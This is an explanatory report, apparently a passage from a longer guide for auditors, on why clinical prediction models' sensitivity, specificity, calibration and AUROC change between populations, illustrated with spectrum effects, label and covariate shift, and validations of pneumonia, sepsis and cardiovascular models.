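In a review cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues, researchers checked how often sensitivity and specificity varied with the prevalence in each study. They examined 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies of diagnostic tests, leaving out case-control studies. In eight of the 23, they found a statistically significant association with prevalence, and in all eight specificity was lower where prevalence was higher. Sensitivity showed no consistent pattern overall.

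The effect was modest on average, with specificity falling by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point that prevalence rose. But within one meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity could differ by as much as 40 points between the lowest and highest prevalence. For CT scans that look for blood clots in the lungs, estimated sensitivity was 69% and specificity 97% at a prevalence of 25%, compared with 98% and 58% at a prevalence of 82%.

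Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. They took 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, and again excluded case-control designs. Within each meta-analysis they sorted the studies into four groups by prevalence. They then compared the odds that a test would correctly identify a diseased patient, and the odds that it would correctly clear a non-diseased one:

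| Prevalence group | Odds ratio for sensitivity | Odds ratio for specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
| Second quarter | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| Third quarter | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Highest quarter | 1.47 | 0.47 |

Sensitivity and specificity both changed steadily with prevalence, in the same directions as in Usher-Smith and colleagues' simulation of a continuous population. Murad and colleagues think the earlier reviews may have been too small to detect the change in sensitivity.

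Suppose the invented model's development population was in the highest quarter and the new clinic is in the lowest. Dividing the odds of 9 to 1 by 1.47 gives a sensitivity of 86% at the clinic, and dividing them by 0.47 gives a specificity of 95%. The PPV would be 26% instead of 16%. These figures are only illustrative, because the odds ratios are averages over hundreds of unrelated tests, and a particular model's sensitivity and specificity could easily change in the opposite directions.

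The journal letter *Why sensitivity and specificity were ‘associated with’ prevalence in a Big Data study* objected that the 6,909 data points come from different tests for different conditions in different settings. Nothing logically connects a study of lung clots with one of stomach infections, for example. The letter adds that a low-prevalence setting requires a highly specific test. If doctors choose their tests accordingly, average specificity would be higher where disease is rare, even if each test's specificity were the same everywhere.

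This objection would be decisive against a simple plot of all 6,909 studies. It is weaker against the main analysis, because Murad and colleagues defined the prevalence groups within each meta-analysis, where the studies mostly concern the same test and condition. When they also fitted a separate model within each meta-analysis and pooled the results, the associations had the same directions as in the main analysis.

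The letter also defends the traditional teaching that the mix of patients can affect sensitivity while specificity should be constant across settings. For example, a home pregnancy test becomes more sensitive with more days since conception. If anything, the data suggest the opposite, since both large analyses found that specificity varied with prevalence, but only the larger one found that sensitivity did. The French smear results also show how selection can change the mix of people without the disease.

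Murad and colleagues acknowledge that they compared different studies and did not follow one test as its patients changed. The studies may also have differed in how strictly they defined the disease or in the threshold they used. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews that supplied the data discussed spectrum effects, so there was little information about how severe the disease was in each study. They regard prevalence as a possible stand-in for severity, and advise doctors to compare the prevalence among their own patients with that in the published studies. A large difference may mean the patients differ in other ways too.

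### When the reference standard is wrong

A rival explanation is that the test itself does not change. Barton and colleagues distinguish a test's real sensitivity in a population, which nobody can observe with certainty, from the estimate researchers get by comparing the test with a reference test in a sample. If the reference test misclassifies some patients, the estimate can vary with prevalence while the real sensitivity stays the same.

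In this example, the invented model has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% in both populations. The reference standard detects every case of the disease but also wrongly labels 2% of non-diseased patients as having it. If its errors are independent of the model's, the model flags 10% of the wrongly labelled patients, the same share as among other non-diseased patients.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
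|---|---|---|
| Diseased, and labelled diseased | 200 | 20 |
| Not diseased, but labelled diseased | 16 | 19.6 |
| All patients labelled diseased | 216 | 39.6 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 180 + 1.6 = 181.6 | 18 + 2.0 = 20.0 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 84% | 50% |

At the clinic, almost half of the patients whom the reference standard labels as diseased are actually healthy. The model correctly leaves most of these healthy patients unflagged, but the auditor counts each unflagged patient as a missed case. The apparent sensitivity is therefore 50%, although the model finds 18 of the 20 real cases. The apparent prevalence also doubles, from 2% to about 4%.

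An auditor with access to a better test can check for this problem with fairly little extra testing. The model appears to miss about 20 patients per 1,000 at the clinic, but only two of them have the disease. Giving those 20 patients the better test would show this, whereas if milder disease had really halved the model's sensitivity, the test would confirm most of them as cases.

A reference standard that misses cases similarly lowers measured specificity, mainly where the disease is common. If it missed one case in ten, the invented model's measured specificity would be 88% at a prevalence of 20% and 80% at a prevalence of 60%. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports the same tendency from a mathematical model, in which measured specificity falls further below true specificity as prevalence rises, while the error in sensitivity shrinks.

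These errors produce higher sensitivity and lower specificity as prevalence rises. Murad and colleagues found this pattern and accept that flaws in the reference standards may have contributed to it, but their data can't show how much of it is real. The *Helicobacter* study is better evidence of a true spectrum effect, because nearly a third of the positive PCR results in Mozambique would have to be wrong to explain the gap with Portugal.

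*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman) treats an imperfect reference standard and spectrum bias as separate problems. Auditors have good reason to do the same. A spectrum effect means the model really does perform differently at the clinic, so staff may need a different threshold or model, but replacing the model would not fix a faulty reference standard.

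Even without outright mistakes, the definition of disease can change a test's measured sensitivity. *Visual inspection with acetic acid as a cervical cancer test* compares the same cervical tests with several reference standards. When any low-grade or worse abnormality on colposcopy and biopsy counted as disease, prevalence was 23% and the smear's sensitivity was 30%. When only high-grade abnormalities counted, prevalence was 10% and sensitivity was 45%. When disease was inferred statistically from the agreement between several tests, sensitivity was 42% or 56%, depending on the number of patient groups assumed. In the modelled tuberculosis test, sensitivity among people seeking care rises from 68% to 80% if the reference is a molecular sputum test instead of a laboratory culture, because the molecular test misses many of the same mild cases.

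That last example breaks the assumption that the errors are independent. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity and compared it with reference standards that were wrong 2%, 10% or 18% of the time. Independent errors commonly make a classifier look worse than it is, but strongly correlated errors can make it look better. In an extreme case, a classifier no better than a coin toss could still get a fairly high Matthews correlation against a reference standard with 30% correlated errors.

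Correlated errors are a particular risk for clinical models, because developers often train a model on doctors' judgements and then test it against the same kind of judgement. Suppose the invented model also flags all of the 2% of healthy patients whom the reference standard mislabels as diseased at the new clinic. It would then appear to catch 37.6 of the 39.6 "diseased" patients per 1,000, a sensitivity of 95% instead of 50%. Whether or not the errors were correlated, the model would find the same 18 truly ill patients and give staff the same 98 false alerts.

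## Which performance measures should carry over, and under what assumptions?

Until the new clinic has confirmed diagnoses, an auditor can forecast the invented model's performance there only by assuming that something stays the same. The forecast of a 16% PPV assumed that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The main alternative is to assume that patients with the same symptoms and test results have the same risk of disease in both places. These assumptions give different forecasts, and they can't both be true when the prevalence changes.

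### Label shift and covariate shift

Let X be everything the model takes in about a patient, such as age, blood results or an image. Let Y be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. P(Y) is then the prevalence, and P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is. P(X|Y) describes the inputs of patients with a given disease status, and P(Y|X) gives the risk of disease for patients with given inputs. The joint distribution of inputs and disease splits in two ways:

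P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, define the shifts by which part changes and which stays fixed:

Label shift: P_dev(Y) ≠ P_target(Y), but P_dev(X|Y) = P_target(X|Y)

Covariate shift: P_dev(X) ≠ P_target(X), but P_dev(Y|X) = P_target(Y|X)

Under label shift, inputs have the same distribution in the target population as in the development population, both among patients with the disease and among those without it. The model's scores therefore also have the same distribution within each group, so sensitivity and specificity at any given threshold, the likelihood ratios and the AUROC all carry over. Predictive values and calibration do not. The forecast for the new clinic was a pure case of label shift.

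Under covariate shift, the new patients may be older or sicker, but two patients with the same inputs have the same risk whichever population they come from. A well-calibrated model stays well calibrated, while sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC can all change.

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why the two assumptions conflict. Under label shift, the likelihood ratio for any inputs X stays the same, so the odds of disease given X change in proportion to the prevalence odds. A fall in prevalence from 20% to 2% divides both odds by about 12. Inputs that correspond to a 50% risk in the development population would correspond to a risk of about 7.5% at the clinic.

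### A covariate shift in numbers

Suppose a model sorts patients into a low-risk group, where 5% have the disease, and a high-risk group, where 40% do. It flags only the high-risk group. These risks are the same at two hospitals, but half the patients at one hospital are low-risk, compared with 90% at the other.

| Per 1,000 patients | 50/50 mix | 90/10 mix |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients with the disease | 25 of 500 | 45 of 900 |
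| High-risk patients with the disease | 200 of 500 | 40 of 100 |
| Prevalence | 22.5% | 8.5% |
| PPV | 40% | 40% |
| NPV | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 89% | 47% |
| Specificity | 61% | 93% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Sensitivity almost halves because more than half of the second hospital's cases arise among its many low-risk patients, whom the model doesn't flag at either hospital. The model's risk estimates are as accurate as before, and an alert means the same thing to a clinician, but an auditor who saw only the sensitivity might think the model had broken. The hospital may still reject a model that finds fewer than half of its cases, but retraining on the same inputs would not help.

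An auditor who assumed label shift here, carried over the 89% sensitivity and 61% specificity, and recalculated the PPV for a prevalence of 8.5% would predict 18%, less than half the true figure.

The PPV stays at 40% only because every flagged patient has the same risk. Suppose half of the flagged patients at the first hospital had a risk of 20% and half had a risk of 60%. If the lower-risk patients made up three quarters of those flagged at the second hospital, the PPV would be 30%, even though every individual risk estimate would still be correct. Calibration therefore carries over more reliably under covariate shift than the PPV of a whole set of alerts does.

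### Which way the causes run

One way to choose between the assumptions is to ask what causes what. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2025) starts from the principle that the frequency of a cause is independent of the mechanism by which it produces its effect. An influenza season changes how many people have influenza, but not how influenza affects their temperature. He defines a shift in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, with the mechanism unchanged. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which also covers disease severity.

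Diagnosis usually infers a cause from its effects. A stroke, for example, changes the brain, and a model looks for that change on a CT scan. If a stroke centre sees more strokes than a general hospital, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not, which is called label shift. Discrimination (sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC) should then carry over, but calibration should fail.

Prognosis usually predicts a later effect from its causes. Van Amsterdam gives the example of predicting cardiovascular events over ten years from age and diabetes, first in general practice and then in a diabetes clinic. Everyone at the clinic has diabetes, so that input no longer distinguishes patients, and the AUROC will probably fall. But a 60-year-old with diabetes may well have the same risk in both places, in which case calibration carries over.

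In a third case, the input (X) and the disease (Y) share a cause. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If the proportion of smokers changes, neither P(X|Y) nor P(Y|X) stays fixed.

Van Amsterdam simulated diagnosis and prognosis in three settings. His diagnostic test has an average result of 0 in people without the disease and 1 in people with it, with a standard deviation of 1. In his prognostic example, the input fixes each patient's risk, and the settings differ in how those risks are spread. His parameters imply these figures for a model that uses the input as well as possible:

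| Setting | Diagnosis: prevalence | Diagnosis: AUROC | Prognosis: average risk | Prognosis: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 20% | 0.76 | 9% | 0.70 |
| General practice | 33% | 0.76 | 33% | 0.65 |
| Hospital | 50% | 0.76 | 33% | 0.61 |

When only prevalence changes, the diagnostic AUROC stays the same but calibration changes. A test result of 0.5 is equally likely with and without the disease, so a patient with that result has a risk equal to the prevalence. A model developed in screening, where prevalence is 20%, would estimate that risk as 20%, but in the hospital it is 50%.

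The prognostic model is perfectly calibrated in all three settings, yet its AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.61. Average risk is the same in general practice and in hospital, but the hospital patients' risks are closer together, which makes the patients harder to rank. So a prognostic AUROC can drop without a change in prevalence.

The proof that calibration carries over requires the model to be perfectly calibrated for every combination of inputs, and the target population to contain no combinations that the development population lacked. If a model overestimates risk only in older patients, its average calibration will worsen in populations with a larger share of older patients, even under a pure covariate shift.

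To test the theory, van Amsterdam reused a review of cardiovascular prediction models. He measured how much each model's AUROC changed from its original value in later validations, relative to how far the original was above 0.5. These relative changes varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models, covering just 11 models. The review also had no usable calibration figures, so half of the theory went untested. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is too limited for an auditor to rely on heavily.

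Van Amsterdam argues that if earlier validations found identical calibration and identical discrimination at several hospitals, this mostly indicates that the hospitals were too alike to test the model. He finds it more reassuring when the measure that the theory predicts will change does change and the other stays the same.

His account of diagnosis is hard to reconcile with the evidence that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence. He acknowledges that evidence and suggests that a "disease" may itself be an abstraction from some underlying biological process. For example, in a town where more of the diabetic patients have glucose levels near the diagnostic cutoff, glucose affects the test result the same way as elsewhere, but P(X|Y) is different. Label shift is therefore most plausible for diseases that take much the same form wherever they occur.

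### Models with mixed inputs

Sorting models into diagnostic and prognostic is only a rough guide to which performance measures carry over. Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020), in *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, describe two simple models for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. One uses APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease. The other uses the concentration of tau protein in the fluid around the brain, which the disease alters. Both models are diagnostic, but only the gene model predicts from a cause, so Piccininni and colleagues expect it to stay better calibrated in a new population.

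Most models built from hospital records use both causes and effects of disease, such as age and temperature. Van Amsterdam suggests that developers who want dependable performance should, where possible, choose inputs that are all causes or all effects. Mixing them isn't always harmful, though. Suppose the low-risk and high-risk groups in the two-hospital example are younger and older patients. The disease causes a cough in 80% of those who have it, and 10% of the others cough too, so a cough multiplies the odds of disease by 8. An older patient with a cough then has a risk of 84%, and a younger one 30%. Both figures hold at both hospitals, because age accounts for the whole difference in prevalence. A model that used only the cough, developed at the first hospital, would give everyone who coughs a risk of 70%. That would be correct on average there, but the true figure at the second hospital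 would be 43%.

If the second hospital's prevalence differed because of an outbreak, which neither model has as an input, both models would be miscalibrated.

Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, tested models with different sets of inputs on simulated patients. They drew a causal graph from the medical literature and fitted equations to data on 1,737 older people. They generated populations of 10,000 and changed one thing at a time, for example lowering the average age from about 73 to 35.

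Calibration error was measured as the average gap between predicted and observed risk. After the change in age, this gap grew by 0.30 for a logistic regression that used only effects of impairment, such as brain volumes and memory scores. It grew by 0.009 for one that used only direct causes and by 0.031 for one that used every variable. The AUROCs of the three models changed by a few hundredths at most, so an auditor who tracked only AUROC would have missed the first model's large loss of calibration.

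The size of that failure is probably unrealistic. The fitted equations made impairment slightly less likely with age, although doctors know the opposite is true, so making the population 38 years younger cut the share with impairment only from 70.0% to 68.3%. Average scores on a memory test still rose from 27.3 to 29.6, so a model that relied on them would have underestimated the risk. In a milder test, which cut the share of people with APOE ε4 from 47% to 5%, the models based on causes and on effects differed by only 0.008. Leaving out the effects also reduced discrimination, since the models with every variable had the highest AUROCs.

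Hospital records also contain inputs that are neither causes nor effects of the disease, because they depend on staff decisions. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that predicts severe dementia within two years, partly from whether the patient has been prescribed the drug donepezil. At a clinic that prescribes donepezil only to patients with advanced symptoms, a prescription is a strong warning sign. A model developed there would probably overestimate the risk at a clinic that prescribes the drug at the first signs of dementia.

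The timing of measurements can cause similar problems. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), models that used simple features of the measurement pattern did best on a random split of the data but performed worse when that pattern shifted, as it can between weekdays and weekends. Ignoring the timing did not solve the problem. The most robust model learned to predict the measurement pattern along with survival.

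Neither label shift nor covariate shift describes simultaneous changes in several parts of P(X, Y), which Butler and colleagues consider more common than not in healthcare. In their invented example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, where the inputs look different. The investigators reweight the data, the standard remedy for covariate shift, with little success. The model fails because the hospitals use different monitors, which produce different readings for the same patient. The investigators should have recalibrated the measurements.

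### The objection that no measure is intrinsic

Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, doubt that either set of measures can be relied on to carry over. They use the sufficient-component-cause model, an idea from epidemiology in which an outcome occurs when every member of at least one complete set of causes is present. Their example is APOE ε4 as a marker for later Alzheimer's disease. Some carriers never develop the disease and some non-carriers do, so at least two other kinds of cause must be at work:

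- T is the marker, here the gene variant.
- U stands for the universal causes, without which nobody develops the disease.
- V stands for alternative causes, which can take the place of the marker.

The disease then occurs in people who have U together with either T or V. If the three are independent, and P(T), P(U) and P(V) are the shares of people who have each, the measures follow:

PPV = P(U)

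NPV = 1 − P(U) × P(V)

Sensitivity = P(T) / (P(T) + (1 − P(T)) × P(V))

Specificity depends on all three shares in a more complicated way. Both predictive values carry over if P(U) and P(V) are stable, which means that Alzheimer's disease is more common in some populations only because more people there carry the gene variant. Sadatsafavi and colleagues call this unrealistic for many outcomes. Sensitivity carries over only if alternative causes become more common in exact proportion to the odds of having the marker. Sadatsafavi and colleagues found no simple account of how causes would have to vary for specificity to carry over. When they varied the causes singly and in combination, sensitivity and specificity never both stayed the same.

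In their numerical example, the shares with T, U and V are 25%, 30% and 15% in the source population, and 30%, 40% and 20% in the target population. Prevalence rises from 10.9% to 17.6%. The table compares the true figures with those forecast under each assumption.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source population | 69.0% | 80.4% | 30.0% | 95.5% |
| Target population, true figures | 68.2% | 78.2% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
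| Forecast: predictive values carry over | 74.1% | 76.1% | 30.0% | 95.5% |
| Forecast: sensitivity and specificity carry over | 69.0% | 80.4% | 42.9% | 92.4% |
| Forecast: proportional odds | 70.3% | 75.7% | 38.2% | 92.3% |

The proportional-odds forecast is their own proposal for cases where only the new prevalence is known. It multiplies the odds of T, U and V by the same factor, here 1.44, chosen to match the new prevalence. The reasoning is that there are no grounds for attributing the change in prevalence to one kind of cause more than another.

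Assuming that the predictive values carry over gives the worst PPV forecast, off by 10 points. The other two forecasts are about equally good. Sensitivity and specificity hardly changed in this example, so assuming that they carry over caused little error, even though the assumption is strong in theory.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues also simulated 10,000 random pairs of populations for each of several scenarios, and no method was best in all of them. Carrying over predictive values was perfect when only the marker's frequency varied. When all three causes tended to rise and fall together, carrying over sensitivity and specificity did better than carrying over predictive values. Proportional odds did better still, unsurprisingly, since it assumes that the causes move together. They did not test any of these methods on real patients.

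The choice matters a good deal for the invented model. Suppose that it predicts a future disease instead of detecting a present one. Its predictive values can't carry over to the clinic unchanged, because 2.7% of unflagged patients in the development population had the disease. With the same predictive values, the clinic's prevalence would be at least 2.7%, but it is actually 2%. Assuming proportional odds gives a PPV of 29% with 6% of patients flagged, while assuming that sensitivity and specificity carry over gives a PPV of 16% with 11.6% flagged.

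For a diagnostic test, Sadatsafavi and colleagues reverse the model, so that a positive result requires U and either the disease or V. Sensitivity is then P(U), and the false-positive rate is P(U) × P(V). In a test for tuberculosis, U might be enough bacteria in the airways, and V might be old lung damage that looks like the disease. Both can easily differ between a hospital and a village, so the model describes the spectrum effect.

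This is compatible with van Amsterdam's theorems, which hold whenever their conditions do. He also accepts that a prognostic model can become miscalibrated when variables outside it change. The disagreement is over how often that happens, and so how far an auditor can trust a model that uses only causes. QRISK3, a British cardiovascular risk score, has up to 22 predictors, and Sadatsafavi and colleagues doubt that the causes it omits, such as environmental exposures and access to preventive care, are the same in other populations. Their doubt seems reasonable, particularly when a model moves between countries.

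### Questions to ask about a particular model

An auditor can begin by asking whether each input causes the disease, results from it, or reflects a staff decision, with particular attention to the inputs that most influence the score. If most inputs are effects of the disease, the auditor can reasonably start from the developer's sensitivity and specificity and recalculate the predictive values. If most are causes, the predicted risks are the better starting point, and sensitivity and specificity need recalculating for the local mix of patients. Inputs that reflect staff decisions support neither approach unless the two sites work in the same way.

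Which assumption is plausible depends on why only 2% of patients at the new clinic have the disease. If they are younger and the model uses age, covariate shift may be approximately correct. If the disease is out of season but those who have it are as ill as usual, label shift is more likely. If the patients are better vaccinated and the model has no input for vaccination, their risk at given inputs will be lower than in the developer's data.

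How patients entered each group also matters. Sampling at random from diseased and non-diseased patients separately changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y). Admitting patients by a criterion the model uses, such as an age limit, changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). Referral based on a doctor's worry generally preserves neither P(X|Y) nor P(Y|X), since the worry may rest on something the model's inputs don't capture.

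For a diagnostic model, the auditor should ask clinicians at both sites how advanced the disease usually is when they find it, and which other conditions they most often confuse with it. If their answers differ, the auditor has reason to distrust the published sensitivity and specificity, even if every input is an effect of the disease.

The two sites may define the disease or an input differently. Butler and colleagues point out that the definition of sepsis changed from one based on inflammation to one based on organ failure, so a model trained under the old definition predicts a different outcome. They also mention body mass index, which one site may measure and another may take from what patients report. Neither shift assumption allows for such differences, so they have to be fixed directly.

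Finally, the auditor need not settle which assumption holds if the answer wouldn't change what the clinic does. If the invented model were prognostic, for example, staff would have to check between six and seven people per case under one assumption and between three and four under the other, and the clinic might accept either figure. The alert rate in silent mode may help show which forecast is closer, but only diagnoses from the clinic's own patients can confirm the PPV.

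## How much has accuracy changed when clinical models reached new patients?

Researchers have tested diagnostic models on patients from new hospitals since the 1960s, and accuracy has usually fallen. In 1961 the American physician Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, using Bayes' rule and assuming that symptoms were independent. The model failed on patients from elsewhere. Bruce and Yarnall then tried data from three sites and had the same problem, which they attributed to differences in how often patients with a given disease showed a given symptom. This means P(X|Y) had changed, so correcting the prevalence alone would not have fixed the model.

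About a decade later, Alvan Feinstein, who would co-write the 1978 review of spectrum bias, argued that probabilistic diagnosis was flawed from the start because the accuracy of observations, the prevalence and even the definitions varied between sites. A decade after that, the British surgeon Tim de Dombal doubted that data from one site could ever produce a diagnostic program that worked at others. Later studies have far more patients, but most still can't show how much of a drop in accuracy comes from case mix and how much from scanners, records or the definition of the disease.

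### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana.

A program trained on Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.80 on new patients from Mount Sinai and 0.72 on patients from the NIH. A program trained on NIH images had an AUROC of 0.75 on new NIH patients and 0.70 on Mount Sinai patients. Neither program did significantly worse on Indiana patients, but the Indiana set included only 39 images with pneumonia. The NIH program's 95% confidence interval there was 0.64 to 0.81, so a sizeable loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

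Patients at Mount Sinai were 16 years older on average than those at the NIH, and 46% of their images showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 12% at the NIH. Most Mount Sinai images also came from portable machines, and the two systems used different software to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports. The drop of 0.05 to 0.08 therefore combines the effects of differences in patients, equipment and labels, and the study provides no way to separate them.

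Zech and colleagues isolated one effect of prevalence. A program trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUROC of 0.93 on new patients from those two systems, but 0.82 in Indiana. Mount Sinai had supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia and only 20% of those without, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave an AUROC of 0.86. A program could identify the source of more than 99.9% of images.

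The researchers then built training sets in which pneumonia affected 5% of patients overall but was sometimes much more common at one system than at the other. When prevalence was equal at the two systems, the program did as well in Indiana as on its own test patients. When prevalence differed tenfold, its score on its own test patients rose, but that gain disappeared in Indiana. A difference in prevalence between the training hospitals can therefore inflate the AUROC that the developer reports.

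### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US company that supplies electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The AUROC was 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and about 12% of its alerts were correct.

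A later study followed the model at nine networked US hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and mid-2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was commoner and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the figures for each hospital:

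| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The association between AUROC and sepsis rate depends heavily on hospitals A and B, where the model was little better than guessing. Among the other seven hospitals, AUROC shows hardly any trend as the sepsis rate rises from 4% to 8%. The sepsis rate is probably a rough proxy for how complicated the patients are, and a poor one in the middle of the range.

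Case mix also probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Epic's figures and everyone else's, because even the two best hospitals reached only 0.72. Part of the gap comes from the reference standard. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the 2021 study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted cases billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by flagging those patients.

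### Epic's other tools

Patel and colleagues pooled 22 studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. Among the tools that hospitals use to flag acutely ill inpatients, the sepsis model fell furthest short of Epic's own results, with a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Accuracy doesn't always fall when a model moves to new hospitals, though. The deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests.

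Results for the deterioration index also show that AUROC can be only loosely related to prevalence. At the University of Michigan, 20.6% of patients with COVID-19 deteriorated, compared with 4.2% of other inpatients, but the AUROC was 0.80 in both groups. In a different group of 500 COVID-19 patients, 24.6% deteriorated and the AUROC was 0.63.

The selection of patients seems to matter more for Epic's end-of-life index, which estimates the risk of death. The AUROC was 0.82 among 215,731 people aged 65 or older, 2.7% of whom had the outcome. It was 0.73 among patients with metastatic cancer and 0.71 among cancer inpatients, where more than 23% had it. The index can easily separate a healthy 66-year-old from a dying one, but ranking people who all have advanced cancer is much harder. However, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.89, higher than in any of the three groups.

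### Cardiovascular models in clinical trials

Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, ran 158 tests of 104 published models on patients from publicly available clinical trials. Where the developers had reported an AUROC, the median fell from 0.76 in their own patients to 0.64 in the trial patients. Since an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, the typical model lost about half its ability to rank patients.

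Gulati and colleagues attribute roughly half of that loss to a narrower case mix, since trials admit people by strict criteria, which makes the participants more alike. The rest arose because the models' predictions did not fit the new patients.

Clinical experts who did not know the models' original AUROCs also judged how similar each trial's patients were to those used to develop the model. In the 57 tests with no clinically relevant differences, the median loss was 30%, and about two thirds of that came from case mix. In the other 101 tests, the median loss was 55%, according to the project's full report, *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*.

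Predicted risks could be wrong even when the new patients resembled the development patients. The typical gap between predicted and observed risk was half the average risk, and it was no smaller in trials with similar patients. Of the models, 91% had a lower net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one, at one or more thresholds between half and twice the outcome rate. Similarity can therefore give an auditor some reassurance about a model's AUROC, but not much when staff will act on the predicted risks.

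These losses may be larger than an ordinary hospital would see, since its patients are more varied than a trial's. The full report also covers 2,030 published validations of cardiovascular models. Their median loss of discrimination was only 11%, and a quarter found at least a slight improvement. Published validations may overstate the models' performance because the developers often run them. Of the 1,382 models in the registry, 58% had no external validation.

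### Epic's second sepsis model

Epic replaced its sepsis model in 2022. The new version lets each hospital fine-tune the model on its own past patients, and by August 2025 it was in use at 731 hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it at four US health systems, collecting 227,091 encounters after the model went live. For each system they picked the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

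| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate among patients analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
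| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site. Still, its AUROC differed by 0.10 between sites, even though every site had fine-tuned the model. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37.

The table also shows that a PPV forecast that adjusts only for prevalence can be far off. Applying Bayes' rule to Michigan's sensitivity and specificity with MetroHealth's lower sepsis rate gives a PPV of about 6%, but the actual PPV at MetroHealth was 20%. Specificity was much higher where sepsis was rarer, as in the simulations of a disease on a continuum, and this more than offset the lower prevalence.

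Wong and colleagues think case mix explains a good part of the difference. The Michigan and Oregon patients all came from large referral centres, which treat more complicated illness, and more of their sepsis began after admission, which earlier research had found harder to predict. Length of stay probably matters too. The model produces a score every 15 minutes, and a single score above the threshold flags the whole stay, so a Michigan patient with 93 scores has many more chances of a false alarm than a MetroHealth patient with 11.

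But the four sites also differed in their routines. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, and because sites vary in how quickly they can run one, the researchers had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases. The reference standard was also not independent of the alerts, because a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, which an alert may prompt them to do. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed the same after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. With four sites that differ in this many ways, nobody can say how much of the variation in accuracy is due to case mix.

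### Other reasons sepsis results differ

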